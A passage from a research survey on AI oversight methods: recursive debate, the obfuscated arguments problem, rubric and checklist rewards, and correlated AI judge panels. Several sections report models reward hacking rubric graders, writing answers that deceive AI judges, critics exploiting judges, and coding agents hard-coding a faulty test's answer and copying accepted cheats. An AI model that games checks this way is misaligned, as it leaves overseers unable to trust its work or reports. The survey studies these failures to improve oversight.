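The figures also depend on how Ought combined the judgments. It chose the settings for each depth after seeing the results, and nobody tested them on new trees. At depth 2, the best setting in effect took the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and rejected the tree if any of those estimates fell below 23%. Using the median judge's estimate and a threshold of 75% would have reduced accuracy to .55.

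Relying on the most sceptical judge may have worked because it partly offset the participants' shared bias towards believing the steps. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those that the experts had written to be false.

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under a middle setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out that evidence was missing. People in the fault-tree experiments likewise hardly noticed missing branches.

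Eight of the nine trees also had steps that were still too complicated, and some quotations were misleading out of context. To support a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review. The judges could not see that evidence because the method depends on limiting what they see.

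Twelve true claims failed under the same setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these. Others failed because the evidence was spread too thinly to quote. For example, a reviewer might show that a film is good through a long description without saying so.

### AI models as step-by-step judges

AI judges can check many more steps than Ought's participants could, but requiring every step to pass still leads to valid arguments being rejected. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model divide mathematical proofs into steps and judge each one. The proofs it accepted were more often correct than those accepted by a model that judged whole proofs, but it rejected so many valid proofs that its overall accuracy was lower. When GPT-5 judged whole proofs,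 it accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and a majority vote over five judgments did not fix this.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tried a stricter method on 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. An AI agent had to write out each step in more detail, list what the step relied on, and give a source or proof for every outside theorem. It accepted a proof only when it had verified every step.

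| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Strict agent, based on Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

Averaged over three runs, the agent and plain sentence-by-sentence checking each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The agent caught every flawed proof, including one that all the other methods missed in every run, but it rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One of these proofs assumed that a certain kind of group is linear, which experts take for granted but the general definition does not guarantee. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when Sun just asked it to find any flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects that the model had learned from online discussions of these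 proofs. With so few proofs, it is hard to say how much the agent's more elaborate procedure adds.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate seems to avoid compounding errors, because the human judges only one small point. If the debaters split an argument of about a million steps in half 20 times, they can reduce it to one step. But the verdict depends on the opponent's ability to pick the half that contains the flaw each time. Early theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always do this.

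In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions, such as one about icebergs. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factors to say which. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater splits that range again. Suppose there are eventually 1,000 small ranges and only one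 contains a factor. Picking at random will then lead to a true claim, and a win for the dishonest debater, 999 times out of 1,000.

The honest debater can't refute a long argument just by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a valid argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

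An AI cannot always write out every step, either. Its reasoning may be short because it uses concepts that people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version with steps a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's job. A *prover*, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims. An *estimator*, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim but does not have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with her chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses if she did not.

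Suppose Alice supports her conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can also say that exactly one is false, so he doesn't have to accept the conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she is probably right, but she gains little because Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice, because she has to show where Bob is wrong and she doesn't know either.

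Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without much more computing power. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The problem must split repeatedly into smaller ones, ending in questions that humans answer correctly.
- An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. The paper calls this provability.
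- The argument must be *stable*, so that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion.
- Each split must have few parts. Each additional subclaim multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight.

Stability is the most restrictive of these. The paper measures it with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support a drug. Ten of the 40 would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its steps, any one failure overturns it, and ρ is 20. The protocol saves substantial work over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, but helps little with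 long chains of steps, where errors compound most.

If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a false claim, but true claims may fail too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. A corrected version of the paper, dated July 2026, fixes a mistake in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem. The guarantee also assumes that training brings the debaters to the game's equilibrium, which real training may not do.

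### When the judge defers to the model

All these proposals assume that people judge the final small question on its merits, but people may instead trust the AI because it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and stated how confident they were. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

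The guidance made no significant difference to accuracy: participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have worked about as well as 20 minutes of research. After that research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The guidance was also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

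In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75% of the time and people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. People who saw a one-turn argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model outperformed either one alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they did not converse with the model, and each additional message was associated with a lower chance of a correct answer. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so the messages may have done no harm. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest.

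That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 70. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, a person who defers to it on the other 60 will get 40 + 45 = 85 right on average, more than either would alone. But the person catches the model's errors only on questions they could already answer, so they would catch none on work entirely beyond them.

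Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods and that their null results provide little evidence about stronger ones, such as debate over several rounds. Their comparison is still useful for judging those methods, because an oversight method adds little if it does no better than always accepting the model's answer.

### Debates with human and AI judges

Debate might counteract deference by making the judge hear an objection. Most experiments show the judge a whole short debate instead of splitting it recursively, so they test the value of hearing both sides more than the value of judging a single step.

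In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims after a debate and were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

A larger experiment had less encouraging results for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve among people who questioned a single AI arguing for one answer; it ended at 48.8%.

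The gain is evidence for debate, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two answers. These two groups each had fewer than 100 people, so chance could account for the gap between 57.6% and 48.8%. Combining people's votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate affected AI judges differently depending on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger AI judges were still far more accurate than the people, but they had started with more knowledge and had less room to improve. When panels of identical AI judges had to reach a consensus, discussion made them less accurate. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer,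 even when their own had been right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to report the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on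 a critic.

Those judges assessed models that had not trained against them. During training, a model can learn what its judge wrongly rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge remained accurate for much longer. Training with the critic raised the best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers, but the model kept that accuracy as training continued. This helps developers who have no correct answers, because they can't tell when to stop training.

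In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle flaw in a long argument.

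## Scoring AI answers with rubrics and panels of judges

Checking every step suits an argument that fails if any step is false. But many AI answers, such as medical advice or a research summary, can be good in some respects and poor in others. To score them, developers often use a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria. A judge assesses each criterion separately, and a rule combines the assessments into one score.

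### A linear model with yes-or-no cues

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. This method divides the work much as Dawes recommended. Experts, or an AI model working from an expert's answer, choose the criteria and decide whether each should raise or lower the score. A judge, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a fixed sum combines the results.

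Dawes's formulas used the same cues for every applicant, but a rubric is often written for a single question. The weights in such a rubric can't be estimated from past outcomes, so someone has to choose them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes building criteria from interviews with senior experts, who followed broadly similar steps but differed in emphasis. Those differences should matter little in a weighted sum, which is usually insensitive to the exact weights. But anything the whole profession overlooks would also be missing from the criteria.

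One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. Full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended starting dose in the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on four of the seven criteria in the published rubric.

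| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full correction | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the test results indicate a severe case | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | 16 | 9/16 = 56% | 11/16 = 69% |

Answer A gives the right dose and the reason for it, but no calculation. Answer B does the calculation and mentions that doctors usually start with less, but recommends all 780 units. A doctor giving an overall rating might give A 8 out of 10 and B 2, because B could harm the patient. Yet B has the higher rubric total, and would keep it until the weight on the dose rose above 7.

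Noise or a halo effect could still distort the doctor's overall rating, for example if A's blunt tone made a bad impression. Both affect the sum less, and a developer can see why B won and correct the weights.

### Rubric scores against overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as a training reward. A small Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The researchers kept 1,000 conversations for testing.

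| What the judge saw when rating each answer from 1 to 10 | Test score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Also an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The gap between 23.9% and 35.9% combines the benefits of the rubric and the reference answer. The rubric added about 4 points where both methods used a reference answer, and 8 where neither did. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. In a separate comparison, rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, but by only 7% on a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

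In every row, the judge gave one overall rating, even when it could see a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up the criteria with fixed weights, but an overall rating made with the rubric worked better. In Yu and Kuncel's hiring study, by contrast, fixed sums usually beat the psychologists' overall ratings. Perhaps a judge who has read the rubric can still penalise a dangerous dose more heavily than its listed weight allows. The weights made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

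Rubrics also helped AI judges recognise better answers. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with copies deliberately made worse. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. However, flaws added on purpose are probably easier to spot than the mistakes in two honest attempts.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a broader comparison. A large Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests, partly by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The same model then scored answers on each item 25 times and averaged the scores, while small programs checked items such as required keywords. The researchers used the weighted averages to train a smaller Qwen model. They trained other copies of it with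 two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with 25 overall scores from the same AI judge working without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | AI judge, no checklist | AI judge, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (following instructions) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (following instructions) | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
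| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. Both AI judges averaged 25 scores, so noise reduction alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the three benchmarks on which checklists came first test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, as checklists do. Skywork did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

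Given two existing answers, the reward models were much better than the checklists at picking the one the benchmark labelled as better. On reasoning questions, Skywork agreed with the labels 98.1% of the time and the checklists 88.5%. As with Li and Cai's supervisors, training with the more accurate scorer did not always produce the better model.

### AI judges and experts disagree about structure

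AI judges can also agree with one another about an improvement that experts do not see. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested a method that leads a language model through several steps to analyse a collection of documents. The model looks for hidden assumptions, missing topics and recurring patterns, then challenges its own conclusions. The researchers compared this method with a single prompt, using 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

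AI judges from three developers all scored the structured analyses higher than the single-prompt ones. The advantage was 16% to 32% with Claude Opus 4.6, 9% to 25% with GPT-5.2, and 8% to 27% with GLM-5. Four experts who did not know which method produced which analysis disagreed. Two preferred the single prompt because its results were more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the structured method for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

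The AI judges scored the structured method furthest ahead on making assumptions explicit. The experts who preferred the single prompt thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. The rubric did not cause the AI judges' preference, since judges from two of the model families chose the structured analysis in 96.2% of comparisons without any scoring criteria. Four experts are too few to show what specialists in general prefer, but the study shows that agreement among AI judges from different developers can reflect a shared taste.

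### When a model learns the score

Training a model to raise its rubric score changes its answers, so a cue that once indicated quality can stop doing so. Using a rubric only to grade finished answers does not have this effect.

In the bicarbonate example, a writer who explains the danger of correcting the acidity too fast usually understands why the first dose must be small, so the explanation is a good sign in ordinary answers. But because it is worth 4 of the 16 points, a model trained to score well can learn to add a stock sentence about the danger to every answer, even one that recommends the full dose. If the judge accepts any mention of 150 units as a recommendation, the model may also learn to mention both 780 and 150. An answer that does both scores 100% without telling the reader how much to give.

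People do the same when they know how an organisation will score them. If the University of Oregon had published its admissions formula, applicants could have raised their grade averages by avoiding difficult courses. A weaker student with a 3.8 from easy courses could then have overtaken a stronger one with a 3.5 from hard ones. Checking the formula against earlier students would not have revealed the problem, because they chose their courses without knowing it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

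*RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues measured what AI researchers call *reward hacking*, or over-optimisation, in 2023. They trained against one reward model and checked the results with a "gold" model that stood in for the true goal. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured two ways a model can game a rubric, by exploiting a grader that applies the criteria wrongly or by exploiting the criteria themselves. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models from different developers then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

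Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met, and calculated how much of the new credit all three reference models rejected:

| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

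Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference models on 83% of the medical criteria. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader kept gaining reward, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer merely implied, and treated a related topic as if it were the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

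The rubrics were also a problem. Even with the better grader, the three reference models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric. When they judged without it, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

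Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because it is easier for a rubric to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights. The judges without rubrics were also AI models and could be wrong. But if they shared the preference for explicit structure found in the ICLR study, they should have favoured the trained model's longer answers.

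These results also make gains on HealthBench harder to interpret. Three-quarters of its scoring weight rewards answers for including things, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same difference there between judgments made with and without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' higher scores may therefore overstate how much their models' answers improved.

Training a model against a better judge can still produce deceptive answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not. Models easily gamed the judges that did not reason. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge, but they did so by learning to write answers that deceived other AI judges too. Those answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks in the checklist experiment.

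### Attempts to stop the gaming

Mahmoud and colleagues' results support using a more accurate grader, although it costs more. With that grader, the loss in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

They also devised a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require an outside judge. They collect answers the model writes with the rubric in view, then compare how likely the model is to write them with and without it. The gap closes as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' rubric scores, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the signal cannot be used to detect a bad rubric. With the better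 grader, it kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model.

Developers can also add criteria against padding. In early checklist experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist. It required a direct response in a suitable tone without unnecessary information. They do not report this item's separate effect. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that AI-written criteria of this kind may be too vague, because writing good ones requires predicting how a model will fail.

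Other proposals change the rubric or the reward:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains against the same complete list twice. This makes individual criteria harder to exploit but cannot supply a missing one.
- *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins.
- *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used known answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either alone.
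- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases. Researchers can then see when a model starts to exploit them, and test whether a monitoring agent notices.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Developers also combine several AI judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. The formula for shared error gives the number of independent judges that would reduce noise as much as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

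equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models labelled pairs of sentences, for example by whether the second followed from the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels pick the better of two AI answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for products sold online.

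| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, leading models | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, several model families | 21 | .36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | .19 | 3.8 |

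Unanimous verdicts are much weaker evidence than they seem. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Across all 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other sets of sentences, the judge that turned out to be best beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between Kohli's panel and a panel whose judges erred independently.

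Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies that their errors correlate only .08 to .16. This comparison favors people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. Kohli's finding about the AI judges does not depend on this scoring method, because they were worth only 2.0 independent judges on a test whose answers did not come from a human vote.

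Judges can be accurate without being independent. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were each right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Three independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. Adding small open models made the panel more independent but lowered its accuracy to 91.5%. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

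Choosing models from different developers does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated .53 within a model family and .34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the two models with the most similar errors, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which may help explain this.

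Panels can still remove biases that their members do not share. Apollo Research (2026) had AI judges rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding work. Some models were consistently harsher than others, and averaging different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly. But in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a set of five AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0% of the time. Three of the five used the same underlying model, but all five had the bias.

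Ignoring shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. When ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not all independent evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

The judges in these panels are correlated even though they work separately. AI agents that can see one another's work can become far more correlated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test each, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code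 that failed the test, or report the problem.

Agents based on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Suppose half of all teams have an accepted cheat in their record. About 49% of agents will cheat overall, and the correlation between two members of the same team will be 0.45² / (0.49 × 0.51), or about .81. By the formula for panels, a team of 16 agents is worth only 1.2 independent ones. Tests of single agents would not reveal the correlation, because it comes from the team's shared record.

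Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. When an honest teammate gave the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

Vaid's rates may not apply to panels of judges, because the agents were doing the work rather than judging it. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Carro and colleagues' AI judges also tended to join the majority, so recording each verdict before any discussion makes as much sense for AI panels as for human ones.
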